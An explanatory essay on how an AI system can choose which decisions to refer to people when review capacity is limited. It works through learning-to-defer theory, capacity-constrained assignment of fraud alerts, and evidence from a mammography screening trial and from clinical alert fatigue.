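# Rationing Human Review: How an AI Should Choose What to Refer When People's Attention Is Limited

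## Why an AI must choose which decisions to send to people

Deferral means handing a decision to a person or group instead of letting an AI make it. A bank's fraud model defers when it passes a doubtful payment to an analyst. A coding agent, an AI that writes and runs software on its own, defers when it asks its user for permission. Most research on deferral has treated it as a question of accuracy, that is, of when the machine is likely enough to be wrong that someone else should decide. But an AI system can also produce decisions far faster than anyone can read them. People will never look at most of what it might refer, so something has to determine which decisions they do see.

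Foster (2026) writes in *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* that one person can follow one AI agent closely but not a fleet of hundreds, so overseeing a fleet means deciding where to direct limited attention. Foster calls for escalation policies (an escalation is one matter sent to a person for decision) that weigh the disruption of interrupting someone against the risk of letting an agent act alone.

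People's attention was scarce before AI. The economist Herbert Simon wrote in a 1971 essay that "a wealth of information creates a poverty of attention". Conversable Economist's *Economics of Information Overload* (2015) reprints the passage, in which Simon compares information to rabbits. More rabbits leave less lettuce, which then has to be shared out, and more information leaves less attention in the same way. Simon added that most of the burden of a message falls on whoever reads it, and that a new computer or office relieves the rest of an organisation only "if it listens and thinks more than it speaks". *Useful thoughts on attention and information overload from 1971* (Caulfield, 2018) picks out his example of a foreign ministry whose teletypes fell behind whenever a lot was happening in the world. The ministry bought much faster printers, apparently without anyone asking whether the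 officials or the minister could read the larger volume. An AI that refers every doubtful case repeats this mistake, because it gives people more to review without giving them more attention to review it with.

### From rejecting a case to deferring it

The formal theory goes back to Chow, whose *On Optimum Recognition Error and Reject Tradeoff* (1970) gave the best rule for a pattern-recognition system that may reject a question, meaning decline to answer it. Take a yes-or-no question on which a wrong answer has a loss of 1 and a rejection has a loss of c, and let p be the probability that the right answer is yes. Answering yes has an expected loss of 1 − p, and answering no has an expected loss of p. Rejection is the best option when both of those exceed c, which happens when p lies between c and 1 − c. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) uses c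 = 0.2 as an illustration. The system then answers yes whenever p is above 0.8, whether it is 0.88 or 0.96, answers no when p is below 0.2, and rejects in between. If c is above 0.5, the system never rejects, because the more likely answer has an expected loss of at most 0.5.

Chow's penalty c is the same for every rejected case, which assumes that whoever handles those cases is equally good at all of them. *Predict Responsibly* (Madras, Pitassi and Zemel, 2017) drops this assumption and calls the resulting approach learning to defer. Its example is a model that detects melanoma but does badly on the non-pigmented kind. Under Chow's rule, the model should pass those cases to a doctor. If the doctor is even worse at them, however, the model should answer despite its uncertainty and save its referrals for illnesses the doctor knows well or can run further tests for. Similarly, if the doctor's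 decisions are biased against some group of patients, a less biased model should defer fewer of that group's cases. The paper also proves that Chow's approach is the special case of learning to defer in which the human's expected loss is the same for every case.

Mozannar and Sontag (2020) give the simplest form of the rule in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*. If all errors are equally bad, the model should defer whenever the expert is at least as likely to be right as the model's best guess. The model's confidence alone is therefore not enough to decide whether to defer. A model that is 95% sure should still defer if the expert would be right 99% of the time, while one that is only 60% sure should keep a case that the expert would get right 55% of the time.

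That second instruction causes trouble when people are slightly better than the model at nearly everything, because the rule then sends them nearly everything. Mozannar and Sontag allow for a penalty on each query to the expert, which would reduce the number of referrals, but somebody has to know how large the penalty should be. *Human-AI Collaboration in Decision-Making* (Leitão, Saleiro and colleagues, 2022) lists managing human capacity among the basic problems that research on learning to defer had not addressed, and Lykouris and Weng made a similar criticism in *Learning to Defer in Congested Systems* (2024).

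### When people can take only k of N cases

Another line of work limits how many cases a system may reject instead of setting a penalty for each rejection. *MOBA* (2019) describes one such model, by Pietraszek, which needs penalties only for errors. This is useful because, as *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021) explains, people often cannot set a penalty for rejection, for instance when errors and rejections are measured in different units. A hospital can say how many specialists are on duty, but it would struggle to say how many minutes of a specialist's time equal one missed tumour.

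Capacity, then, is the number of matters a reviewer or body can consider properly in a given period, and the review budget is the number of deferrals the AI may make in that period. Nothing guarantees that the two match. Suppose for now that they do, that N cases arrive, and that people can take k of them. For each case, let a be the probability that the AI gets it wrong, h the probability that people get it wrong, and s the stake, meaning the cost of a wrong decision. Leaving the case with the AI costs s × a on average and sending it to people costs s × h. The difference is the gain from deferral:

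gain = s × (a − h)

If the AI decides everything, the total expected loss is the sum of s × a over all N cases. Deferring a case reduces that total by the case's gain and doesn't affect the other cases. So the best policy defers the cases with the largest positive gains, up to the limit of k, even if that leaves some slots empty. If a policy deferred a case with a smaller gain than one it left to the AI, swapping the two would lower the total.

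Five cases with invented numbers show how far this departs from "refer what you are unsure about".

| Case | AI error (a) | Human error (h) | Stake (s) | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.45 | 0.40 | 10 | 0.5 |
| B | 0.30 | 0.05 | 10 | 2.5 |
| C | 0.10 | 0.02 | 100 | 8 |
| D | 0.40 | 0.10 | 2 | 0.6 |
| E | 0.05 | 0.05 | 100 | 0 |

With no deferrals, the expected cost is 23.3. Suppose people can review two cases. Deferring A and D, the two the AI is least sure of, lowers the expected cost by 1.1, while deferring C and B lowers it by 10.5, more than nine times as much. The AI is 90% likely to be right about C, so a system that deferred only when unsure would not refer C, even though review helps most there. A is close to a coin toss for both people and the AI, so review helps little. E carries the same stake as C, but deferring it gains nothing because people err on it exactly as often as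 the AI does. Other simple rules also gain less than deferring C and B. Ranking by stake alone picks C and E and gains 8, and ranking by the gap in error rates alone picks D and B and gains 3.1.

A third slot would go to D and add 0.6. Economists call this gain from one more unit of capacity the shadow price. A case is worth deferring only if its gain exceeds the shadow price. With two slots, only B and C qualify. With one slot the shadow price would be 2.5, and with four it would be zero, since only E would be left. An AI that knows the shadow price can decide one case at a time by comparing each case's gain with it, without seeing the other N − 1 cases. An employer can also use it to judge whether another hour of review is worth paying for.

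Okati, De and Gomez-Rodriguez (2021), in *Differentiable Learning Under Triage*, proved the general result for a cap b on the fraction of cases that people handle. The best policy defers a case when the model's expected loss minus the human's exceeds a threshold t, and t is the value of τ, zero or above, that minimises the average over all cases of

τb + max(gain − τ, 0)

As τ rises, the first term grows at rate b, and the second shrinks at a rate equal to the share of cases whose gains exceed τ. The two rates are equal when a fraction b of cases have gains above τ, so referring those cases uses exactly the budget. If fewer cases than that have a positive gain, τ is zero and some review capacity goes unused.

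That theorem takes the model as given. Okati and colleagues also show that a model trained to handle every case is usually not the best one for handling the remainder, because it was partly fitted to cases that people will take. *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (Alves, Leitão and colleagues, 2024) argues that such specialisation is unwise in practice, because a model that has neglected the cases meant for people will do badly on them when people are unavailable. This objection looks right where capacity varies, as it does in most offices.

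*The Algorithmic Automation Problem* (Raghu, Blumer and colleagues, 2019) tested a version of the ranking on photographs of the retina, which doctors examine for diabetic eye disease. Doctors working alone had an error rate of about 5.5%. An algorithm that read every photograph reduced this to 4%, and dividing the photographs between the algorithm and doctors reduced it to about 3.5%. The best automation rate (the share of cases the AI decides itself, which machine-learning papers call coverage) was therefore below 100%, even though the algorithm beat the doctors on average. The algorithm made no errors on roughly 40% of the images, but far more than its average on a small set. Part of the improvement, though, came from doctors having fewer images to read, which let several of them judge each one. The study is therefore better evidence for combining sorting with extra effort than for sorting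 alone.

### One reviewer, a team, a body that deliberates

The value of k depends on who does the reviewing. An individual reviews matters one at a time. *Motivational and Emotional Controls of Cognition* (Simon, 1967) describes the central nervous system as a serial information processor that works through its goals in turn and needs a separate mechanism to interrupt it for anything urgent. For such a reviewer, k is roughly the length of the working day divided by the time a proper review takes.

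If ten people work in parallel for six hours a day and each matter takes one person half an hour, each person can consider 12 matters a day and the team can consider 120. But each person has a separate limit and different strengths, so the team's total isn't enough to plan from. Alves and colleagues point out that a rule that picks the best person for each matter could send everything to one expert.

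If the same ten people must decide together, as a committee or a full court does, they can again consider only 12 matters a day, and each matter uses five hours of human time. Adding members does not raise the number, and may lower it if each new member wants to speak. The body can split into panels, but then some members decide on behalf of all. The shadow price of having such a body take up a matter will therefore tend to be much higher than that of an analyst's half-hour. Human error also means something different here. On a question such as how much a town wants to spend on its roads, the council's considered decision is close to being the standard of correctness, so h is small almost by definition and the gain from referring the question depends on how badly the AI would guess.

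### What the ranking takes for granted

The calculation assumes that the reviewer's error rate, h, stays the same however many cases arrive. But people tire and hurry, so Raghu and colleagues write human error as a function of the effort spent on a case. Even a small rise in error can outweigh the gain from another referral. Suppose the reviewer of B and C also accepts D and, being slightly more rushed, now errs on C 3% of the time instead of 2%. Reviewing D gains 0.6, but the higher error rate on C loses 1.0, for a net loss of 0.4. The extreme case is rubber-stamping, which means approving without an examination that could have led to refusal. A reviewer who approves whatever the AI proposes has the same error rate as the AI, so h equals a, every gain is zero, and the AI is deciding everything.

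Gains can also be added together only if the cases are independent. If C were the first of forty identical cases and one ruling settled them all, deferring it would gain 320, not 8. If no single ruling would settle them all, a simple ranking would fill the slots with copies of C. Deferring a case today also delays later ones, because it adds to the backlog of cases sent for review but not yet decided. Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues (2026) count that delay against each deferral in *To Defer or Not to Defer?*.

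The AI also has to estimate a, h and s. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (2021), a survey, warns that even Chow's simpler rule is inappropriate when a system has only estimated its confidence from data, as every real system has. Human error is even harder to estimate, because learning to defer often requires human predictions on every case, or correct answers that do not come from the same humans, as Leitão and colleagues note. If the AI estimates its error on C at 0.02 when it is really 0.10, the estimated gain from review is zero and the AI keeps C. Nobody then discovers the mistake in settings like the one Saketos and colleagues study, where only human review reveals the right answer. They address this by assuming the worst about the AI's accuracy on any kind of case until enough reviews have come back, which uses scarce review capacity to learn how accurate the AI is.

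Even perfect estimates would not help if whoever escalates wants something different from the reviewer. Simon's remark about who bears the burden of a message applies here. A sender who gives up none of their own time when the reviewer reads a case, and who will take the blame for anything missed, does best by sending all five cases, including E. A sender who would prefer not to hear a refusal can report the stake on C as 5 instead of 100. The calculated gain from reviewing C is then 0.4, below the shadow price, so the reviewer spends the day on B and D.

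## Fraud alerts and a team with a fixed daily capacity

The ranking in the previous section did not distinguish between reviewers. On a bank's fraud team, each analyst has their own daily limit and is better at spotting some kinds of fraud than others, so the bank has to decide who sees an alert as well as whether anyone does. Alves and colleagues, most of whom work at the fraud-detection company Feedzai, designed DeCCaF (deferral under cost and capacity constraints framework) for this problem.

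The setting is applications to open a bank account. An alert model screens every application and flags the suspicious ones. DeCCaF then assigns each flagged application to either an analyst or a second AI model to accept or reject. Nobody reviews the applications that the alert model lets through. In one set-up, the alert model flagged about 5% of legitimate applications and 52.1% of fraudulent ones, so nearly half of the fraud never reached DeCCaF.

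### How DeCCaF assigns a batch

The first of DeCCaF's three parts is a classifier that estimates the probability that a flagged application is fraudulent. An estimate of 0.7 means the AI has a 70% chance of being right if it rejects the application and a 30% chance if it accepts it.

The second part estimates how likely each analyst is to be right about each application. One analyst normally handles each alert, so fraud teams rarely have every analyst's verdict on every case. Alves and colleagues therefore train one model for the whole team, which takes an application and an analyst's identity as input and needs only one verdict per application. Pooling the records helps when each analyst has judged too few cases to model separately. Training still requires the correct answers, which a real bank often lacks for applications it rejected because it never finds out whether those customers would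 have committed fraud.

The third part is a solver, a program that searches for the best way to share out a whole batch of applications, such as a day's alerts. Let p(i, d) be the estimated probability that decider d, who may be an analyst or the AI, is right about application i. Let A(i, d) be 1 if d receives i and 0 otherwise, and let H(j) be the number of applications that analyst j can take from this batch. The solver's task is to

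maximise Σᵢ Σ_d p(i, d) × A(i, d)

subject to

Σ_d A(i, d) = 1 for every application i

Σᵢ A(i, j) ≤ H(j) for every analyst j

The aim is to maximise the expected number of correct decisions. The first condition gives each application to exactly one decider, and the second keeps each analyst within their limit. The published formula has "arg min", which would select the worst assignment, but the text around it describes a maximisation. It also has an equals sign in the second condition, so every analyst gets a full quota even if the AI would do better on some of those cases. Alves and colleagues mention that an upper limit can replace the equals sign. An upper limit suits rationing better because it lets slots stay empty when review would not help.

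The batch has to match the period over which people's time is limited. An analyst who can review 12 alerts a day can review 240 in a month of 20 working days, but a solver given only the monthly figure could assign all 240 to one morning. Large batches are also hard to solve, because the number of possible assignments grows very quickly and proving that one is the best can take an extremely long time. The researchers used CP-SAT, a solver from Google, and found no significant improvement from running it for more than 60 seconds.

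### Why choosing case by case falls short

Suppose two analysts, Ana and Ben, each have one slot left, and two cases arrive. The table gives each decider's probability of being right.

| | Ana | Ben | AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Case 1 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| Case 2 | 0.90 | 0.55 | 0.60 |

A system that takes the cases in order gives Case 1 to Ana, who is the best at it. Ana then has no slots left, so Case 2 goes to the AI, the best remaining decider. The expected number of correct decisions is 0.95 + 0.60 = 1.55. Giving Case 1 to Ben and Case 2 to Ana raises it to 0.90 + 0.90 = 1.80. Ben is nearly as good as Ana at Case 1, so using Ana's slot there gains only 0.05 but loses 0.30 on Case 2.

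A system can also find the better assignment by giving each decider a shadow price, which is a penalty for using their limited capacity. Wu, Kher and Smyth (2026), in *Learning to Assign Prediction Tasks to Agents with Capacity Constraints*, proved that the best policy gives each case to the decider with the highest accuracy after subtracting this penalty. Here, any penalty between 0.05 and 0.30 for Ana's slot works if Ben and the AI have no penalty. With a penalty of 0.10, Ana's score on Case 1 drops to 0.85, below Ben's 0.90. Her score on Case 2 drops to 0.80, which is still above the AI's 0.60.

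The right penalty for using each decider isn't known in advance, so Wu and colleagues adjust the penalties as cases arrive. Their system tracks how far each decider has gone over its target share of the work and subtracts a multiple of that excess from the decider's estimated accuracy, which makes an overused decider less likely to get the next case. In one test, a person and an image-recognition network divided up noisy photographs to classify. The method made fewer errors than random assignment at every division of the work, though across the paper's tests it did not always beat the better decider working alone. Because the method limits each decider's share of the cases rather than the number, every analyst would get twice as many alerts if twice as many arrived. A bank would therefore have to reset the shares whenever the volume changed.

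A solver needs both cases before it can work out that Ana should take the second. That means waiting, which is easier with an account application than with a card payment. A short wait may be enough. In *The Benefits of Delay to Online Decision Making*, Xie, Ma and Xin (2026) proved for a broad class of allocation problems that the loss from not knowing the future shrinks exponentially as the permitted delay grows. Wu and colleagues found a more modest benefit when they divided predictions about bank customers between two machine-learning models. Assigning 100 cases at a time consistently beat assigning them one by one, but much larger batches raised the error rate again because the system had to wait longer to learn from its results.

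### Making a missed fraud count for more

Accepting a fraudster usually costs a bank more than turning away an honest customer. DeCCaF accounts for this through cost re-weighting, which multiplies the penalty for each mistake in training by what that mistake would cost. The models' outputs then estimate the share of the cost at stake that a decider would avoid, rather than the probability that the decider is right.

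The data came without costs, so Alves and colleagues inferred them from the alert model's threshold. If t is the fraud probability at which a bank starts to flag applications, then at exactly t the two possible mistakes should have the same expected cost:

(1 − t) × cost of a false alarm = t × cost of a missed fraud

This gives a false alarm 0.057 times the weight of a missed fraud, so one missed fraud counts as much as about 18 false alarms. The ratio is a rough inference, because a different alert model would have given a different one. The researchers also tested ratios five times smaller and five times larger.

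Re-weighting works when a system chooses the best decider for each case separately, but when cases compete for slots, the system must also account for how much is at stake in each. The published solver adds up the re-weighted scores as if every application had the same amount at stake, although a likely fraud has more at stake than an unlikely one. Suppose one analyst has one slot left. The analyst's score is 0.10 higher than the AI's on an application with a 50% chance of fraud, and 0.20 higher on one with a 5% chance. The solver picks the second. But the average stake is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.057 = 0.53 for the first and 0.05 × 1 + 0.95 × 0.057 = 0.10 for the second, so review would save 0.053 on the first and only 0.021 on the second. This is the same mistake as ranking by the gap in error rates alone, which did badly in the previous section. Multiplying each score by the application's average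 stake before adding them up would correct it.

### What nine simulated analysts can show

Alves and colleagues tested DeCCaF on one million synthetic account applications, about 1.1% of them fraudulent. Three of the same authors had helped generate these from anonymised real applications. No large public dataset records the decisions of several people on such cases, so the team simulated nine analysts. Each analyst's chance of error depended on the alert model's score and on a different mix of the application's details. In the training data, one randomly chosen analyst judged each alert, giving about 2,900 verdicts per analyst.

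Combining two alert rates with three cost ratios gave six scenarios. Each had 25 variations, from five random divisions of the training cases and five ways of setting the deciders' limits. The rival methods included random assignment and one-vs-all, which trains a separate model of each analyst and gives each case in turn to the best analyst who still has capacity. One-vs-all is the rule that wasted Ana's slot. The table shows the average cost per 100 alerts, counting a missed fraud as 1.

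| Legitimate applications flagged | Cost of a false alarm | AI alone | Random | One-vs-all | DeCCaF | DeCCaF's wins over one-vs-all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.0114 | 0.96 | 0.80 | 0.84 | 0.79 | 13 of 25 |
| 5% | 0.057 | 4.58 | 4.0 | 3.63 | 3.4 | 19 of 25 |
| 5% | 0.285 | 14.08 | 12.2 | 11.13 | 10.2 | 24 of 25 |
| 15% | 0.0114 | 1.07 | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.74 | 21 of 25 |
| 15% | 0.057 | 4.01 | 3.5 | 3.55 | 3.19 | 25 of 25 |
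| 15% | 0.285 | 6.93 | 6.0 | 5.23 | 4.85 | 24 of 25 |

The abstract gives an average cost reduction of 8.4% without naming the comparison. Based on the averages in the table, the reduction is about 9% compared with one-vs-all and 13% compared with random assignment, so the 8.4% probably refers to one-vs-all.

DeCCaF did not win in the first scenario. It beat one-vs-all in 13 of the 25 variations and random assignment in 14, which is about what chance might produce. False alarms carried the lowest penalty there, and at that penalty level both DeCCaF's and one-vs-all's estimates of when each analyst would be right ranked cases worse than chance did. The same was true in the fourth scenario, yet DeCCaF won clearly. Alves and colleagues point out that a system can still gain in such conditions by choosing well which cases to leave to the classifier. One-vs-all, which models every analyst and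 assigns case by case, did no better on average than random assignment in three of the six scenarios.

It is hard to say how much of DeCCaF's advantage over one-vs-all comes from assigning a whole batch at once, because the experiment changed both the solver and the model of the analysts, which DeCCaF shares across them. The authors credit the shared model. But the two methods ranked analysts' chances of being right about equally well, so much of the advantage may come from the solver. Running one-vs-all's estimates through the same solver would have shown how much.

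The experiment also provides little evidence about whether to refer a case at all. To test how well the methods modelled every analyst, the researchers had the AI decide about a tenth of the alerts and each analyst another tenth, so the automation rate among alerts was fixed regardless of the gains from deferral. An AI that can refer only one case in a hundred faces a different problem, because choosing which case to refer matters more than choosing who reviews it.

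The design favoured the analysts in the comparison with the AI working alone. The researchers set each simulated analyst's average cost near the classifier's, but never above 70% of the cost of rejecting every alert. Judging by the test results, that ceiling was below the classifier's cost in four of the six scenarios. In those four, even assigning alerts to analysts at random should beat the AI.

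Simulated analysts also make errors at rates that do not depend on how many cases they have already seen. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (2026) instead makes human accuracy depend on cumulative workload and sets lower and upper limits on that workload. Simulated analysts cannot react to the system itself, either. Alves and colleagues worry that the system might send the hardest cases to the most skilled analyst, which would lower that analyst's measured performance and possibly their next appraisal. They suggest occasionally giving every analyst some randomly chosen cases, which would allow fair comparisons and supply fresh training data.

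### Why a fixed charge is not a limit

Several earlier methods control the number of referrals with a constant penalty, and the AI refers a case only if the gain from human review exceeds it. Suppose a bank has ten analysts who can review 120 alerts a day in total, and it sets the penalty so that 120 of a normal day's 1,000 alerts have gains above it. If half the team is away, the AI still refers 120 alerts to people who can review 60. If a fraud ring triples the number of alerts and the mix stays the same, the AI refers 360. On a quiet day it refers fewer than 120, and analysts sit idle while the AI decides cases they would have decided better.

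Whether the charge produces as many referrals as the team can handle depends on who is at work and which alerts have come in. If the charge was part of the training, changing it can mean retraining the model. DeCCaF avoids this by leaving capacity out of training and applying the limits when it assigns a batch, so a manager can enter a new capacity H(j) for each analyst every morning. *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (2026) also deals with changing availability, by choosing only among the experts present at each decision. The delay penalty that Saketos and colleagues apply to each deferral adjusts too, because it depends on the backlog.

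### A budget that has to last

An analyst's daily limit resets every morning, but some review budgets are a single total for a longer period, such as a block of specialist hours for the year. An AI can use up that kind of budget too early. Suppose 100 alerts arrive in random order over a week and people can review 20 of them. Review would gain 10 on each of ten alerts, 1 on each of forty, and nothing on the other fifty. An AI that refers every alert with a positive gain runs out of reviews at about the 40th alert, typically after referring four of the valuable alerts and sixteen of the minor ones, for a total gain of 56. Referring all ten valuable alerts and ten minor ones would have gained 110. A fraudster who worked out when the reviews usually ran out could also wait until then to apply.

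Reid, Sühr and colleagues (2024), in *Online Decision Deferral under Budget Constraints*, tie the price of a referral to the rate of spending. Their system starts with a total budget B and a number of cases T, so an even pace would spend B/T per case. It refers a case when

estimated human performance − price × estimated cost of asking > estimated AI performance

The price rises after a case on which the system spent more than B/T and falls after one on which it spent less. Early overspending therefore makes later referrals harder to justify, and underspending makes them easier, which keeps the system from leaving its budget unused. Referrals stop once the budget is nearly gone.

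The system also has to learn how well people decide cases while it is using up the budget for their review. It starts with some random choices, then uses optimistic estimates, which favour options it has little data on. With a small budget, people therefore decide fewer cases, and the system learns less about which cases they should decide.

Reid and colleagues tested this on answers that real people had already given. In one dataset, 396 people had each tried to solve ten knapsack problems, which ask for the most valuable set of items that fits within a weight limit. The machine was a simple rule that performed about as well as people on average but did well on different problems. Asking a person used up part of a budget, based on the time that person had taken. With no budget limit, the combined system clearly beat both people alone and the rule alone. When the budget was limited to half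 a unit or a quarter of a unit per case, the system fell much further short of the best possible choices.

The second dataset contained 28,997 classifications of noisy images by 145 people. The system did significantly worse with the smallest budget and the weaker of two AI models, the combination where human help mattered most. Some people took far longer than others, and the system could not predict who would be slow, so it spent too much of the budget on them.

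The mathematical guarantee has a similar weakness. It requires the budget B to exceed √d × T^(3/4), where d is the number of features that describe a case and T is the number of cases. For 10,000 cases with 16 features, that means 4,000 referrals if each uses one unit of the budget. The condition omits an unknown constant factor, so 4,000 is at best an order-of-magnitude estimate. Still, a guarantee that needs a budget of that size offers little assurance to someone who can review 1% of cases.

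Spending at an even pace also makes sense only if later cases resemble earlier ones. If a wave of fraud arrives in the last week of a four-week budget, only about a quarter of the money is left for the new cases, however serious they are. A bank that expects such waves would do better to keep a reserve. Reid and colleagues leave continuous adaptation to changing conditions for future work.

Recorded answers are better evidence than simulated analysts because the errors are real. But the original researchers, not a deferral system, chose the cases that people in these datasets answered. The recordings therefore cannot show whether people become careless when every case is hard, or start to trust the AI on everything it does not refer. Wu and colleagues, who also replayed recorded human answers, name real workflows as a next step because people's expertise, availability and behaviour may change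 in response to the assignment policy.

### Limiting the questions asked during training

Building a deferral system also takes people's time. If a team has ten experts, a standard training method needs ten answers for every example. *Budgeted Multiple-Expert Deferral* (DeSalvo, Mohri and colleagues, 2025) presents a method that needs fewer. Its budget applies only to training and does not limit how often the finished system may consult the experts.

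The correct answer to each training example is already known, so the only unknown is whether an expert would have got it right. The method starts with a large set of candidate rules for routing cases to experts. For each example, it picks one expert at random and measures how much the remaining rules differ about that expert. The more they differ, the more likely it is to collect that expert's answer. It gives extra weight to answers it was unlikely to collect, to make up for how rarely they appear. It then discards the rules that have done clearly worse than the best one.

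On ten public datasets, this method matched the accuracy of the standard method while asking about 35–40% as many questions with two classes and two experts, and less than 30% as many with more classes and experts. The paper calls these figures a "reduction" in places, but they must be the share of questions that remained. The method asks at most one question per example, so with two experts it asks at most half as many as the standard method, whereas a 35–40% reduction would leave 60–65%.

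Most of the saving comes from asking one expert about each example instead of all of them. With two experts, this halves the number of questions, and choosing which examples to ask about reduces it further, from 50% to 35–40%. With 26 experts, as in a dataset with one class for each letter of the alphabet, one question per example is less than 4% of the number needed to ask every expert about every example. The experts were simulated and unusually simple, each always right about one class and guessing at random on the rest. Real analysts differ less neatly, so it may take more questions to tell them apart.

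A fraud team could use such a method to decide which old alerts its analysts should judge again for training. The team would still need a separate limit for daily work.

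## Breast screening, hospital alerts and the reviewer who tires

The simulated analysts in the DeCCaF experiments made errors at the same rate all day, but real reviewers' error rates change over the day. Medical researchers have measured how people's checking changes with the number and kind of cases they receive. In a randomised trial of about 106,000 women, they also tested an AI that rations human attention.

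### One radiologist or two

In Sweden, two radiologists normally read every screening mammogram (breast X-ray). The second reader catches some cancers that the first overlooks, but few women screened have cancer, so most second readings find nothing. Breast radiologists are also in short supply. The MASAI trial (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence) tested whether an AI could pick out the mammograms that need a second reader. Researchers randomly assigned women at four sites to AI-supported screening or to standard double reading.

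In *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, Lång, Josefsson and colleagues describe how an AI's risk score, from 1 to 10, determined how many radiologists read each mammogram. One radiologist read those scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. For scores of 8 and above, the AI also marked suspicious spots, but radiologists turned on the marks only after first looking at the image without them. They could see the risk score throughout. For the riskiest 1% of mammograms, radiologists were told to recall the woman for further tests unless the finding was an obvious false alarm.

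At least one radiologist read every mammogram, so the automation rate was zero, and the AI rationed second opinions. The table shows how this worked for roughly the first 40,000 women in the AI group, leaving out 306 whose mammograms the AI failed to score.

| Risk score | Mammograms | Readers | AI marks | Cancers detected | Mammograms per cancer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–7 | 30,464 | 1 | No | 6 | about 5,000 |
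| 8–9 | 6,351 | 1 | Yes | 30 | 212 |
| 10 | 2,875 | 2 | Yes | 208 | 14 |

About 7% of the mammograms had a score of 10, and they contained 85% of the cancers that screening detected. Second readings of the 30,464 mammograms with the lowest scores would have found few cancers. Even if they had found as many as the first readings did, that would have been six, or about one for every 5,000 readings.

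*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reported on the whole trial. Radiologists did 61,248 readings in the AI group and 109,692 in the other group. That is 44.2% fewer, close to the interim figure of 44.3%. Nobody timed the readings. Lång and colleagues estimated that the interim saving equalled 4.6 months of one radiologist's work, but they assumed that radiologists in both groups read 50 mammograms an hour. If radiologists work more carefully, and so more slowly, when they read alone, the real saving is smaller.

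Screening found 338 cancers in the AI group and 262 in the other, with almost equal numbers of false alarms (772 and 765). To look for cancers that screening had missed, the trial followed the women for two years and counted interval cancers, which are diagnosed after a clear screening result and before the next screening. Many deferral systems lack this check, which can expose a mistake on a case that the AI had ranked as safe.

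Gommers, Hernström and colleagues published the follow-up, *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, in The Lancet in January 2026. There were 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the control group. That is 12% fewer, but the difference was not statistically significant, and the data are compatible with anything from 35% fewer to 18% more. This range excludes an increase of more than 20%, which the trial was designed to rule out.

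Screening detected 80.5% of cancers in the AI group and 73.8% in the other group, a statistically significant difference. These percentages divide the cancers found at screening by those plus the interval cancers, so they rise when screening finds more cancers, even if just as many appear later. The rates imply about 82 interval cancers in the AI group and 93 in the other. If both groups had had 93, the AI group's figure would still have been 78.4%. Most of the improvement therefore comes from extra detections, some of which may be cancers that would not have caused symptoms within two years. The number of interval cancers is a better measure of what rationing might have missed, and by that measure the AI group did at least about as well with a little over half the readings.

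### What the rationing did and what the marks did

The allocation rule accounts for the entire cut in workload, but not for the extra cancers detected. Mammograms with a score of 10 got two readers, as they would have in the other group, and almost all the rest got one instead of two. That change alone should have left detection unchanged or slightly lower. The extra detections must have come mainly from the information radiologists got from the AI, through the marks, the scores and the instruction about the riskiest 1%. Less tired readers are unlikely to explain the increase, because the same 16 radiologists read for both groups and rolled a die before each session to decide which group's mammograms to read.

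Every group in the trial had either both the marks and the rationing or neither, so the trial can't separate their effects any further. *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening* (Sossavi, Roy and Molière, 2026) pooled 13 studies of about a million screenings and analysed the ways of using AI separately. Where AI decided how many people would read a mammogram, detection was about the same as with ordinary reading (a ratio of 1.02), and first-round readings fell by 44–70%. Where AI only added marks, detection was 31% higher, but that figure comes from two studies and the uncertainty runs from 10% lower to 91% higher. These results fit the division of credit suggested above, but the support is weaker than it looks because most of the studies used old mammograms and the rationing group includes MASAI's own interim results.

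A study by Balta and colleagues, described in *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer imaging*, gives cleaner evidence on rationing. It replayed past screenings as if only one radiologist had read the mammograms that scored 1 to 7. This would have cut the workload by 32.6% without missing any of the cancers that two readers had found.

MASAI's radiologists recalled only 38.9% of the women the AI placed in the riskiest group, though they had been told to recall nearly all of them. In the interim results, 136 of the 189 women they recalled from that group had cancer. If the AI had recalled the whole group by itself, it would have caused hundreds of false alarms.

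Invasive lobular cancer, which can be hard to see on a mammogram, went against the trend. Radiologists found 31 of these cancers in the AI group and 40 in the other. The difference may be chance, and Hernström and colleagues cite an earlier study that does not support the idea that the AI gives these cancers low scores. But if an AI did give one type of cancer low scores, it would do more harm under rationing than under ordinary reading, because a low score removes the second reader and the marks, and is also a sign to the remaining reader that the image is probably normal.

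### When alerts multiply

A mammogram reader expects to spend the session reading mammograms, but an alert interrupts a doctor who is prescribing a drug or talking to a patient. In *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017) studied what happens as these interruptions accumulate, using the electronic records of 112 doctors and nurse practitioners at primary care clinics in and around New York between January 2010 and June 2013. The clinicians received about 1.27 million reminders, for instance to offer a vaccine or a diabetes test, and 326,000 warnings about drug interactions and allergies.

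The typical clinician accepted 19% of the reminders and almost none of the drug warnings. Acceptance of reminders was 30% lower for each additional reminder a clinician received per visit, after adjustment for other differences between clinicians. About a quarter of reminders repeated one that the same clinician had already received about the same patient that year, and acceptance was 10% lower for each five-percentage-point increase in the share of repeats.

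If each additional reminder per visit lowers the acceptance rate by 30%, adding a reminder can reduce the total number that clinicians accept. Suppose a clinician sees three reminders per visit and accepts 20% of them, or 0.6 per visit. With a fourth reminder, the rate drops to 14%, or 0.56 per visit. This assumes that the extra reminders cause the lower acceptance, which Ancker and colleagues' comparison between clinicians cannot establish. Clinicians with many reminders also tended to have sicker patients, and the adjustment for this may be incomplete.

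Acceptance is also an imperfect measure of whether clinicians checked the alerts. Many alerts deserve dismissal, and the study did not review which ones. A clinician who receives more poor alerts should accept a smaller share overall. This may partly explain why clinicians who had dismissed a reminder once dismissed 88% of its later appearances for the same patient. Unless the facts have changed, an AI that repeats a question someone has already answered uses up their attention with very little chance of getting a new answer.

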